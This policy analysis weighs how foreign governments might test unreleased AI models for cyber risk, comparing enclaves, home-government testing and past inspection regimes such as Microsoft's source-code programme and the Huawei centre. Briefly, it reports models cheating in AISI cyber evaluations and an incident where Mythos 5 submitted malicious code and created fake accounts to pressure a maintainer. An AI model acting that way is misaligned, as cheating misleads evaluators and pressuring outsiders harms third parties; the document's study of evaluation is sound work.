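The enclave could solve this by marking the answers itself and releasing only the score. But then AISI couldn't read what the model wrote. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the score alone would count successful cheating as skill. As a compromise, the two sides could release a small sample of answers, or ask a security-cleared person they both trust to inspect the questions first.

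### Tests run by the home government

AISI could also send its questions and marking scheme to CAISI over a classified channel. CAISI, which can already test models in classified settings, would run the test and return the score. The developer would not need to see the questions, and AISI's staff would never have access to the model. This would suit the White House, which wanted American officials to test new models before the British did.

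Britain would have to show the United States its questions, including the ones about unfixed weaknesses in British equipment. It might agree to share them with a Five Eyes partner, since AISI and CAISI have already shared attack prompts for joint tests. France or Singapore would probably find it harder to share theirs.

No government is known to have run a foreign government's secret test in this way. The closest case is the NNSA's later work with Anthropic, although both are American. After testing Claude in a secure environment for a year, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs to look for in conversations about nuclear weapons, written so that Anthropic's staff could see it without learning anything classified.

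Anthropic used the list to build a filter. The company then generated hundreds of artificial conversations, ran them through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The two repeated this several times. In a preliminary test, the filter caught 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it made some mistakes, such as flagging discussions of Middle East news.

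The NNSA kept its classified knowledge secret and Anthropic kept its users' conversations private, yet Anthropic got a working safeguard. AISI would learn much less from a score. Its testers could not follow up on a surprising answer, or help the model past an obstacle to see what it could do next, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

AISI would also have to trust CAISI to test the right model and report the score honestly. It could ask CAISI to run the same questions on an older public model whose score AISI already knew. This would catch mistakes in the procedure, but not deliberate deception, because CAISI could report the older model's score truthfully and change the new model's score. If American agencies were using a new ability in secret operations, they might prefer Britain to underestimate it.

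### The five arrangements compared

The table assumes that AISI uses the same 200 questions each time. In the first two arrangements, AISI would probably have to replace the classified questions.

| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What AISI learns | What each side must trust | What the test can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The questions and answers | The answers | AISI trusts the developer not to keep the questions; the developer trusts AISI with the answers | A substituted model |
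| Developer's secure room | The questions, and how the testers work | The answers, and perhaps details of the model's internals | AISI trusts the developer's computer; the developer trusts the testers not to pass on what they remember | A substituted model, or problems that take longer than a visit to find |
| Government's isolated network | Only what AISI reports | The answers, and possibly the weights | The developer trusts AISI not to copy the model; AISI trusts the developer to supply the right one | Abilities that depend on internet access |
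| Secure enclave | The score, if both sides agree | The score, and the answers if both sides agree | Both trust the chip makers and whoever verifies the enclave | Cheating, if only the score comes out |
| Home government | Only what CAISI reports | The score | AISI trusts CAISI with the questions and the result; the developer trusts CAISI with the model | Cheating, or a false score |

An enclave protects both sides best, but it isn't ready for the largest models. Until it is, AISI can run unclassified questions on the developer's servers for most of its work and send a small classified set through CAISI. Neither route requires the weights to leave the country.

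### What the score gives away

If the developer's previous model answered 60 of the 200 questions correctly and the new one answers 150, AISI knows that the new model is much better at attacking electricity networks, even if it has never seen an answer. Chance could account for about six percentage points either way, far less than the rise from 30% to 75%.

In April 2026, AISI showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, later said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Hurel and colleagues warn that evaluation results reveal a developer's "capability landscape" and the direction of its work. They rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for both these results and training data.

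The two sides can agree to reveal less. The enclave or CAISI could report only whether the model passed a fixed mark, such as 100 correct answers. But AISI must not be able to keep changing the mark, because eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the exact score among the 201 possible scores from 0 to 200.

A single yes or no is also much less useful. It would let AISI warn ministers that a dangerous model was coming, but not tell electricity companies which attacks to prepare for. To do that, AISI would need to know which questions the model got right, which is also the information a hacking unit would most want.

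If the developer or its government wants to keep secret what the model can do, it has to refuse the test or delay it, and a delay works only until the public release.

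## What do earlier cases of foreign inspection show?

Governments have long inspected foreign companies' secrets. Security agencies have read the Windows source code, and international inspectors have searched chemical plants. Several of these arrangements have lasted more than twenty years, even though some of the inspectors worked for intelligence services. None closely resembles testing an unreleased AI model, but they show which safeguards companies accepted and why some companies stopped cooperating.

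### Microsoft's source code

Governments that use Windows want to know that it has no hidden weaknesses. In January 2003, Microsoft launched the Government Security Program, which lets them read the Windows source code (the instructions its programmers write) at no charge (Microsoft, 2003). At the launch, Microsoft offered them a tool for viewing the code and visits to its headquarters to see how it developed and tested Windows.

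NATO and Atlas were the first two members of Microsoft's program for reviewing its source code. Atlas signed on behalf of a Russian state agency whose work included signals intelligence. Microsoft excluded countries under American trade embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). Russia and China could join.

Microsoft's programme had almost 70 member agencies when the company published *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*. It now has more than 100, from over 40 countries and international organisations, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Members can view selected code on a secure, read-only website or inspect it more deeply at one of four controlled centres.

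China's membership caused the most concern. Kozy (2022) explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that CNITSEC, the Chinese body that received Microsoft's code in 2003, belonged to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. When Microsoft renewed the agreement in 2010, CNITSEC's director also ran the ministry's technical bureau. Kozy, who used to work for the FBI, thought CNITSEC had probably been identifying flaws for Chinese hackers since 2003. An American diplomatic cable from 2009 raised a similar suspicion, according to The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010).

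Neither source proves that anyone found a flaw by reading Microsoft's code. Kozy had better evidence about a public database of software flaws that CNITSEC controlled. In 2017, analysts concluded that CNITSEC was probably delaying some entries so that hackers could use the flaws first. Soon afterwards, researchers found that a group working for the ministry had exploited one such flaw a month before it was published. CNITSEC therefore had a motive to misuse the Windows code and a record of similar conduct.

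Through a different programme, Microsoft warns security companies about flaws before it releases the fixes. In July 2025, in response to a suspected leak, it restricted these warnings for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak from the programme led to attacks on SharePoint. The new rule depended on the law in each company's country, so Microsoft did not have to prove that a particular company had leaked anything. An AI developer could apply the same kind of test to a foreign evaluator.

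The comparison with AI is weak for model weights. Someone who reads source code can find mistakes in it, but a government that already uses Windows gains little from another working copy. With weights, experts can learn only a limited amount by reading them, and the main danger is that someone steals a copy. Microsoft's read-only website would protect weights well against copying, but it would be of little use to evaluators, who have to run a model to test it. Microsoft also shows governments code for products they already use, which gives them less of a head start than access to an unreleased model would.

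### Britain's Huawei centre

In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened a centre in Banbury where security experts could examine the products it sold to British networks. This case is closer to AISI's work because people connected with GCHQ examined a foreign company's technology. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* explains that Huawei also paid for the work, but the staff were independent of the company. They held British security clearances.

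From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. Its chair came from GCHQ and, in later years, was the head of the NCSC. Auditors also checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 Ernst & Young found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

The board's findings became steadily worse:

- for 2015–16, it concluded in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated";
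- for 2017–18, it could give "only limited assurance" of this, according to its *2017 Annual Report*, although the centre had done its technical work properly;
- in 2019 it reported further serious faults, which British officials blamed on poor engineering and not on the Chinese state, according to the South China Morning Post;
- in 2020 it described a flaw of "national significance" and had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan for repairs, as Converge Digest reported.

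Even then, the board considered the known risks manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not reliably give the same result twice, so the testers could not repeat it and compare the result with the software in use. AISI has a similar problem when it tests a model on a developer's servers.

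In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of that year, and ordered companies to remove existing Huawei equipment from them by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. The NCSC thought it would be much harder to vouch for products with replacement chips. The evaluation centre had given ministers detailed evidence for years, but the sanctions did more to end the arrangement than anything its testers found.

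The arrangement harmed Huawei mainly by exposing it to public criticism. The centre is not known to have leaked Huawei's source code. But the NCSC could learn about flaws in equipment that other countries also used, and this raised the same worry about GCHQ as AISI's tests do.

Huawei was in a weaker position than an AI developer, though, because it needed British officials' approval to keep selling to an important market. OpenAI and Anthropic can sell in Britain without letting AISI test their models first. The centre also looked for mistakes in the product and signs of sabotage by the supplier, whereas AISI mostly looks at what other people could do with a model that works as intended.

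### Russian reviews of Western software

Russia requires foreign companies to submit some security products for code review before selling them there. Russia says the reviews are meant to ensure that foreign spies have not built in a "backdoor", a hidden way into the system. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) reported that one defence agency, FSTEC, had reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and another 28 in the three years before the article. The FSB, Russia's security service, also demanded reviews. It approves technology products for sale, and the US government has accused it of hacking American targets.

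IBM, Cisco and the German company SAP were among those that agreed. Most reviews took place in "clean rooms" that the companies controlled, where the testers could not copy or alter the code. McAfee held its reviews in the United States, and SAP used a site in Germany.

The most controversial review was of ArcSight, software that alerted much of the US military to possible attacks on its networks. In 2016 its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), let a Russian testing company called Echelon read the source code. According to Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), HPE closely supervised the review at a research centre outside Russia and let no code leave the building.

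That protected HPE from copying, but testers could still remember flaws they found. Echelon's directors had written in 2014 that they found vulnerabilities in half of the software they reviewed. Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, told Reuters that he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but only after warning the developer and getting its permission. On paper, this gave HPE more protection than section 19 gives a developer in Britain, but HPE had to rely on a company that was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB.

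No one Reuters interviewed knew of a hack that resulted from the review. HPE said the Russians had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities", which leaves open whether they found ordinary ones. Attackers who knew of a flaw in ArcSight would still have had to get past other defences to break into a military network.

The clearest failure was that HPE did not tell the Pentagon agency that ran the networks about the Russian examination of ArcSight, and its contract did not require it to. ArcSight was not an isolated case. Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018) found that at least a dozen federal agencies used software that Russian authorities had examined.

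Companies disagreed about the risk. Symantec stopped cooperating in 2016 because it thought one of the laboratories was too close to the Russian state, and lost most of its Russian business as a result. McAfee ended reviews by all foreign governments the following year, according to Reuters' *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017). Other technology companies tried to keep the system going. After American sanctions banned dealings with the FSB in December 2016, they lobbied Washington to soften the ban, as Reuters' *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban* (2017) reported. In February 2017 the US Treasury allowed them to apply for the FSB licences they needed to sell in Russia.

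#### The duty to disclose

In October 2017 Shaheen (2017), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the ArcSight review. Congress responded the next year with section 1655 of the defence act for 2019, which stops the Pentagon from using certain technology unless the supplier discloses foreign access to its code. According to the Pentagon's notice in the Federal Register (2024), suppliers have to disclose:

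- whether any foreign government has reviewed, or has a right to review, the code of a non-commercial product made for the Pentagon;
- whether a government on a special list has reviewed the source code of any product the Pentagon uses or plans to use;
- whether the supplier has sought an export licence for products containing code custom-made for the Pentagon.

The law does not ban foreign reviews. If a review creates a risk to national security, the defence secretary can attach conditions to the Pentagon's use of the product.

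The Pentagon didn't propose detailed rules until November 2024. They would go further than the law, covering reviews by any foreign government or person, according to Steptoe's *DoD Proposes New Rules Requiring Disclosure of Foreign Access to Software Code*. The Pentagon estimated that about 4,100 companies a year won the relevant kinds of contracts.

Under section 1655, a developer that built a special model for the Pentagon would have to report a British review of its code. For an ordinary commercial model, it would have to report only reviews by governments that the United States lists as cyber threats. Tests through prompts alone would probably not count, because the testers never see the code. It is less clear whether weights count as code. A similar disclosure rule written for AI would let Washington find out what AISI had seen without stopping the test.

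### Medicines regulators

American and European regulators inspect the factories that make medicines, and their reports can contain trade secrets about production. Today they share full reports and rely on each other's inspections. It took them about twenty years to get that far:

1. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement, but the part on medicines never fully took effect.
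2. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European regulators began to exchange some confidential information.
3. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them.
4. In March 2017 the two sides revised the 1998 agreement. In August they signed a new confidentiality commitment, as Schwartz (2017), in *Another Brick in the Wall*, describes.
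5. In July 2019 the FDA finished approving the inspection services of all the EU's member states.

The FDA could not share full inspection reports before the 2017 commitment, according to *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union* (The Center for Biosimilars). Even afterwards, it needed a separate confidentiality agreement with each EU country before sending that country unredacted reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*).

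The confidentiality commitments are fairly simple. In those described in the FDA's *EMA Europe*, the American side relies partly on the Freedom of Information Act and the Trade Secrets Act, which also apply to CAISI. Checking that each inspectorate was competent and could keep secrets took longer. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA and EMA sign confidentiality commitment* reports that the FDA formally recognised that its European counterparts had both the legal authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect the information.

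The titles of the commitments mention only information that the regulators will not "publicly disclose". An AI developer would want a promise that also covered sharing within government.

In the most serious known breach, outside hackers broke into the systems of the European Medicines Agency in December 2020, and someone later published stolen documents about COVID-19 vaccines. The regulators kept cooperating, and in 2023 they extended their mutual recognition to veterinary medicines.

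Regulators on both sides save money by not inspecting the same factory twice. They can judge it against established manufacturing standards, while AI evaluators have no comparable standard. The regulators also have legal power over the companies they inspect, which AISI and CAISI do not. A leaked jailbreak could help an attacker, whereas a leaked production method mainly helps a competitor.

### Managed access to chemical plants

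The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors check that chemical plants are not making weapons. Its negotiators knew that inspectors might also learn legitimate industrial secrets. They therefore added a confidentiality annex with the same legal force as the rest of the treaty, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

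The inspectors work for an international organisation, the OPCW. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation, and a country can reject individual inspectors in advance. During a routine visit, staff explain the plant's access restrictions and confidentiality rules. The inspectors can then ask questions and examine records of the activities the country has declared. According to guidance from India's National Authority CWC, escorts can watch everything the inspectors do and ask for copies of the information they gather.

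A country that suspects cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location. Because a site like this may hold military or commercial secrets, the country can negotiate what the inspectors see. These "managed access" rules allow it to:

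- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or substances they break down into, are present;
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, allow only individual inspectors into certain areas.

In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

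The limit on sample analysis is similar to using an enclave that reports only whether a model passed a test. But chemical inspectors know which substances they are looking for, and a plant's secrets are usually separate from any evidence of weapons. An AI model's dangerous ability may be the same one that makes it valuable. An evaluator may also need to explore freely because nobody yet knows what the model can do.

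Inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections of industry. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so the managed access rules remain untested in a real dispute between hostile governments.

Inspectors can also become targets. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. An earlier case was more serious. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the inspection agency's knowledge. Governments had lent that agency many of its staff, whereas its replacement employed its own inspectors. This is the best-documented example of an intelligence service using an inspection as cover, although Iraq was a hostile state and not a company that had volunteered for testing.

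### Common Criteria certificates

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, countries can rely on a single security evaluation instead of each inspecting the same product. A licensed laboratory in one country tests the product, and a national body checks the work and issues a certificate. The other members accept the certificate without seeing the company's secrets. The arrangement began in 1998 with a few countries and now has about thirty members.

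In several countries, an intelligence agency runs the national body that issues certificates. The American body is part of the NSA, and the British one, which stopped issuing certificates in 2019, was part of GCHQ. Other members have accepted their certificates anyway. Those members had less to fear than an AI developer does, because they received only the results of evaluations and did not have to give the NSA or GCHQ anything.

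Countries have been least willing to rely on each other's evaluations where a mistake would matter most. The evaluations have seven levels of assurance. At first, members accepted each other's certificates up to level four, where the laboratory has to examine source code. In 2014 they limited this to level two for most products, unless the evaluation follows detailed requirements written jointly by members. Some European countries accepted each other's higher certificates for products such as smart cards, but only from bodies that had passed additional checks. Any member may also reject a certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

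A certificate doesn't guarantee that a product is secure. In 2017 researchers discovered that certified chips from the German company Infineon produced weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Some governments also wanted to investigate products for themselves, even after certification. Windows 2000 received a certificate in October 2002, and three months later Microsoft launched its source code programme for these governments.

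For AI, this approach would mean AISI accepting CAISI's results instead of testing the model itself, and the developer would have to trust one fewer evaluator. But the two institutes' cyber tests of o1 gave conflicting results, so they would first have to agree on what to measure. A Common Criteria evaluation can also take many months, and a developer may have replaced its model by then.

### Which arrangements lasted?

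| Arrangement | Do the countries inspect each other? | Who inspects? | How has it fared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's source code | No | Government agencies, some of them part of intelligence services | Running since 2003 |
| Huawei centre | No | Cleared experts supervised by a board with a GCHQ chair | Lost much of its purpose after the 2020 ban |
| Russian code reviews | No | Testing companies working for Russian agencies | Symantec and McAfee withdrew |
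| Medicines | Yes | Regulators | Expanded since 2017 |
| Chemical plants | Yes | Staff of an international organisation | Routine inspections since 1997, no challenge inspections |
| Common Criteria | Yes | Licensed laboratories and national bodies | Running since 1998, but more limited since 2014 |

All three arrangements in which countries inspect each other have lasted. A regulator that leaks a foreign company's secrets puts its own country's companies at risk, so each side has a reason to be discreet. Britain can offer American AI developers much less of this protection, because few British companies make frontier models that CAISI could test in return.

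Neither physical security nor proof of harm explains the difference. HPE's safeguards in the ArcSight review were at least as strict as those of a read-only website, but the review caused a scandal because of who the reviewers worked for and because HPE had not told the Pentagon. McAfee stopped its reviews without any known hack, while Microsoft kept China in its programme despite years of suspicion. Microsoft had a large market to protect, so the programme's survival is weak evidence that it was safe.

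The medicines agencies and the Common Criteria members also limited what they shared or accepted until they had checked each other's work. That may have helped, but the six cases are too few and too different to show that it did. All six also became public, so they leave out any company that quietly refused an inspection or never discovered a leak.

The medicines regulators took 16 years to get from their first confidentiality agreements to full recognition. A new AI model may lead the field for only a few months, so a developer and a foreign evaluator would have to agree on most of the terms before the model exists.

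## Should developers give foreign governments access before release?

People who agree that governments should test new models disagree about which governments should do so, and in what order. The White House wants American officials to go first. Britain also wants to test before release, and the EU claims a right to inspect models that Europeans use. Developers have mostly decided for themselves which governments get access, while some researchers would like governments to share results so that fewer governments need it. Few of these parties have stated a general principle, and their positions can be seen mainly in how they have dealt with particular models.

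### The home government goes first

A senior US official gave two reasons in September for wanting new models tested at home before AISI saw them, Stan reported. One, "because they're American companies", is weak on its own, since a company's nationality doesn't make a foreign test harmful. The other, that the government wanted to secure American systems first, is better. As long as a model can find flaws faster than engineers can fix them, every additional government with access is a possible attacker and a possible target for thieves. The home government can also best act on a bad result, because it can order the developer to hold the model back.

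The drawback is that allies stay exposed for longer. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) warned in June that frequent blocks would leave British technology companies "a step behind". She was writing about companies that build products on American models, but the people who defend British networks would have the same problem.

The order of testing can also determine whether an ally gets to test at all. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days and AISI needs three weeks. If they work at the same time, the developer waits 30 days. If AISI has to go second, the developer would have to wait 51 days, and a developer with a rival close behind would probably release the model before AISI had finished.

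Washington could reply that it can warn its allies of anything urgent without giving them the model, but the allies would then have to trust it to pass on what it finds. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos in operations, and American rules allow agencies to keep some software flaws secret. If only the home government has tested a model, nobody else can tell what it left out of a warning. A British test at the same time would give AISI its own evidence, although GCHQ keeps some flaws secret too.

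Going first may also harm American interests. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI argues that American restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on ones with public weights, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A short, predictable wait for AISI would probably not make countries switch to other models, but another ban like the one in June might.

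### Close allies test at the same time

After Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it first, a British government spokesperson said that the risks "do not stop at national borders", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British ministers ask for access before release, though not necessarily on the same day as the Americans. But the 2024 joint tests show that the two countries can test models at the same time, and when the testing period is short, that may be AISI's only chance to test before release.

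A second tester may find what the first one missed without adding much delay, but every tester is another route for leaks. To compare the benefit with the risk, suppose each tester has a 2% chance of leaking something serious and a 50% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw.

| Number of testers | Chance of a serious leak | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
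| 2 | 4% | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 88% |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% |

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the testers work independently. But whatever the exact numbers, the risk of a leak rises almost in proportion to the number of testers, while each new tester adds less benefit than the one before. If testers share methods, as AISI and CAISI did with their jailbreaks, the added benefit shrinks even faster. This favours using two or perhaps three testers, but not ten.

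Testing also carries a more direct risk, that the models being tested will act against outsiders. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, agents did so in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026, after AISI had switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm.

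Such an accident is a reason to check how a government runs dangerous tests before giving it a model without safeguards, but not a reason to exclude foreigners in particular, because developers have had similar accidents in their own tests.

Supporters of this position also have to decide who counts as a close ally. Five Eyes membership is a poor test because it reflects trust between intelligence services, and developers are worried about ties to those services. It also excludes France and Japan, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri list among the countries that have set up bodies like AISI. The medicines regulators offer a better model because they checked each other's competence and secrecy before relying on each other's inspections.

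### Any government whose public is exposed may inspect

The EU comes closest to this position. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, Bot Mutiny reported. The argument is that if Europeans bear a product's risks, their own authorities should be able to examine it without relying on a foreign government's assurance.

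This approach also benefits developers. RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal powers with Trump's executive order, which uses a classified threshold to determine which models the American government sees first. A company can read the AI Act, challenge a demand in court and see whether its rivals have the same duties. The EU also partly addresses the problem of many governments wanting access, because one AI Office can examine a model on behalf of 27 countries.

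But it's unclear what "exposed" means. The Act ties the Commission's powers to the European market. Yet someone could use Mythos to attack a hospital in Lyon even if nobody in France could buy it. If that kind of exposure gave a government the right to inspect, nearly every government in the world would have that right, including those of Russia and China.

Supporters can add the condition that the inspecting government be able to keep secrets. The EU already does this in Article 78 of its AI Act. Microsoft's 2025 rule on early warnings also depended on each country's law, so Microsoft did not have to decide which countries were hostile.

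An AI developer would have to word such a rule carefully, because section 19 allows AISI to hand over its findings despite a promise of confidentiality but doesn't require it to. A rule that excluded every country whose law allows such disclosure would exclude Britain, while one that excluded only countries whose law requires disclosure would not.

A developer with a clear rule can cite it when refusing a hostile government, but may still choose not to refuse. Microsoft kept China in its source code programme, probably in part because China was such a large market. A government with that much commercial influence can ask for whatever access the developer has given Britain. Voluntary access for allies creates the same problem, although a developer could more easily defend that access as part of an existing security relationship.

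### The developer decides case by case

Until the summer of 2026, developers decided who could use their most sensitive models. Anthropic chose who had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both companies have practised this approach more than they have argued for it.

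Butcher notes that Trump has also argued that American developers should largely police themselves. That is hard to reconcile with telling them when they may share a model with Britain. But he may be changing his mind. According to The Straits Times, his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

The developer knows its model best and can tailor each government's access to the purpose of the test. It can give ENISA ordinary access for defensive work and AISI a version without safeguards. It can also withhold the next model from a government that leaks the developer's secrets.

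Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI when he was prime minister, made the main objection, that companies can't "mark their own homework". He told The Star that marking it "is the job of democratic institutions". Letting governments test a model mostly avoids this problem, but the developer can still choose which government does the testing. If AISI looks harder for jailbreaks than another country's institute, a developer could go to the other institute and still advertise that a government had tested its model.

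The withholding of Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it would be to detect a developer punishing a tester for critical findings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that AISI lost access after reporting the fake accounts that Mythos 5 had created. Anthropic neither explained the decision nor linked it to those findings. American pressure is at least as likely an explanation, since Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. But even if Anthropic did not intend to punish AISI, testers elsewhere could conclude that criticizing a developer's model might lose them access.

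#### Do voluntary testers go easy on developers?

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. There is some evidence that this hasn't silenced it. On 23 October, less than two weeks after reports that it had regained early access, AISI published a detailed account of what Mythos 5 had done wrong. But the incident had affected outsiders, so AISI would have had trouble keeping quiet about it, and the model was already in use. Stronger evidence would be AISI publishing a serious finding that only it and the developer knew about.

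Ministers make this harder to judge. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that publishes parliamentary questions and answers. There may be good reasons not to discuss an unreleased model, but after release AISI could publish which models it had tested, for how long and with what access. It would then be harder for developers to avoid a strict examiner without anyone noticing.

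Parliament could also make testing compulsory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan said in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. AISI would then no longer need to please developers, but it might lose some of their help. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to submit their models to AISI while leaving enforcement to another body.

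#### How free is the developer?

Developers may have less freedom to decide than it seems. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access can bring a company contracts and a commercial advantage, and that a company already in dispute with Washington has little power to refuse. Each developer negotiates alone, so a government can put pressure on one at a time.

RUSI recommends a shared industry standard for access, which would make it easier for companies to resist pressure from their home governments. Without one, the home government could in practice decide who gets access, even if the decision is formally the developer's. Narayan seems to understand this risk. Stan reports that he told Bloomberg in October he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement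 was.

### Governments share results instead of access

If one government tests a model and tells the others what it found, most of them don't need access. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, worked out what the two institutes should pass to the international network of similar bodies. She sorted the information by how much harm a leak would do and how much the companies would mind:

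- the institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents by default;
- they should decide case by case on detailed testing methods, early research findings, forecasts and the results of tests on models that are already public;
- they should not normally share access to unreleased models, test results from before release, or developers' secrets such as weights.

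Thurnherr expects sharing to save work and bring countries' standards closer together. Companies would then face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to wherever the rules were weakest.

But her proposal is much more cautious than a system in which shared results replace foreign testing. She would keep results out of the network before release, when a warning is most useful, because they could leak to competitors or rival states and because companies might stop cooperating. She allows, though, that the institutes might share such material with particular trusted allies. For Britain and the United States, her approach therefore looks a lot like testing by close allies, with other countries learning more after release.

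Sharing results can also leave every country relying on one test and inheriting its mistakes, and more secrecy can't fix that. Thurnherr herself warns of a research "monoculture" and thinks several institutes should check some results. The conflicting British and American cyber results for o1 support her view. A government that receives a score also has to trust that the sender hasn't altered it.

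A joint testing body could reduce both problems. Its staff would come from several countries but work for the body itself, as international inspectors of chemical plants do. They could run different tests on the same model, and every member would get the same report. The developer would deal with one organisation and sign one confidentiality agreement.

Members would first have to agree on who could join. American developers would probably refuse to take part if China were a member, but without China the body would be a club of American allies, and other countries might not accept its findings. The body would also need Washington's permission to test American models, so its members would still depend on the US government for access. Even a perfect confidentiality agreement would not stop a government from recruiting an inspector as a spy.

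Britain could try the more modest role of "honest broker". Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could play this role because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. AISI has the expertise, but a country outside Five Eyes might find it hard to see AISI as neutral while it has links with GCHQ and depends on American companies for its models.

### If the developer is French

So far the developer has been American. Suppose instead that Mistral, a French company, has an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, and that both CAISI and AISI ask to test it.

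Mistral may not have agreed to give foreign governments access before release, even though it accepted a testing plan in 2023. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, it was one of nine companies that accepted arrangements for agencies from the EU and ten countries, including the United States and Britain, to test new models before and after release. But the official text of the summit session left each government to arrange testing of models developed in its own country, which suggests that France would be responsible for Mistral's.

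The Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral's policy of not disclosing its training datasets or the "training logic" behind its models. Ordinary queries would reveal neither, but CAISI would still learn how capable the model was, and the NSA has a seat on CAISI's national security taskforce.

Mistral also has a commercial reason to be wary. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French legislators in May that letting Mythos scan the French military's source code would create an "irreparable dependency", according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). He was objecting to France's use of an American model rather than to American testing of Mistral's models, but a company that offers Europeans an alternative to American AI would find it awkward to give American officials access before release.

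| Rule | What it would mean for Mistral | Would its supporters accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Home government first | France tests the model and decides when CAISI can see it | Washington probably wouldn't, if it thought the model could break into American networks |
| Close allies together | CAISI and AISI test alongside France's institute | London probably would, though it would have to offer France similar access to British models |
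| Any exposed government | The United States could demand access to a model on sale there | Brussels would find it hard to object, but would want guarantees of secrecy |
| Developer decides | Mistral can refuse both requests | American developers probably would, since they want the same freedom |
| Shared results | France's institute tests the model and sends its findings abroad | Other governments might, if they trusted the French tests |

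The rule that the home government goes first is the weakest of those compared here. France could say "because they're French companies", and that would be as good a reason as the one the White House gave. If Washington replied that it has better testers, that would be an argument for letting the best testers go first, whatever their nationality. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, so by that standard Britain might sometimes go before the United States.

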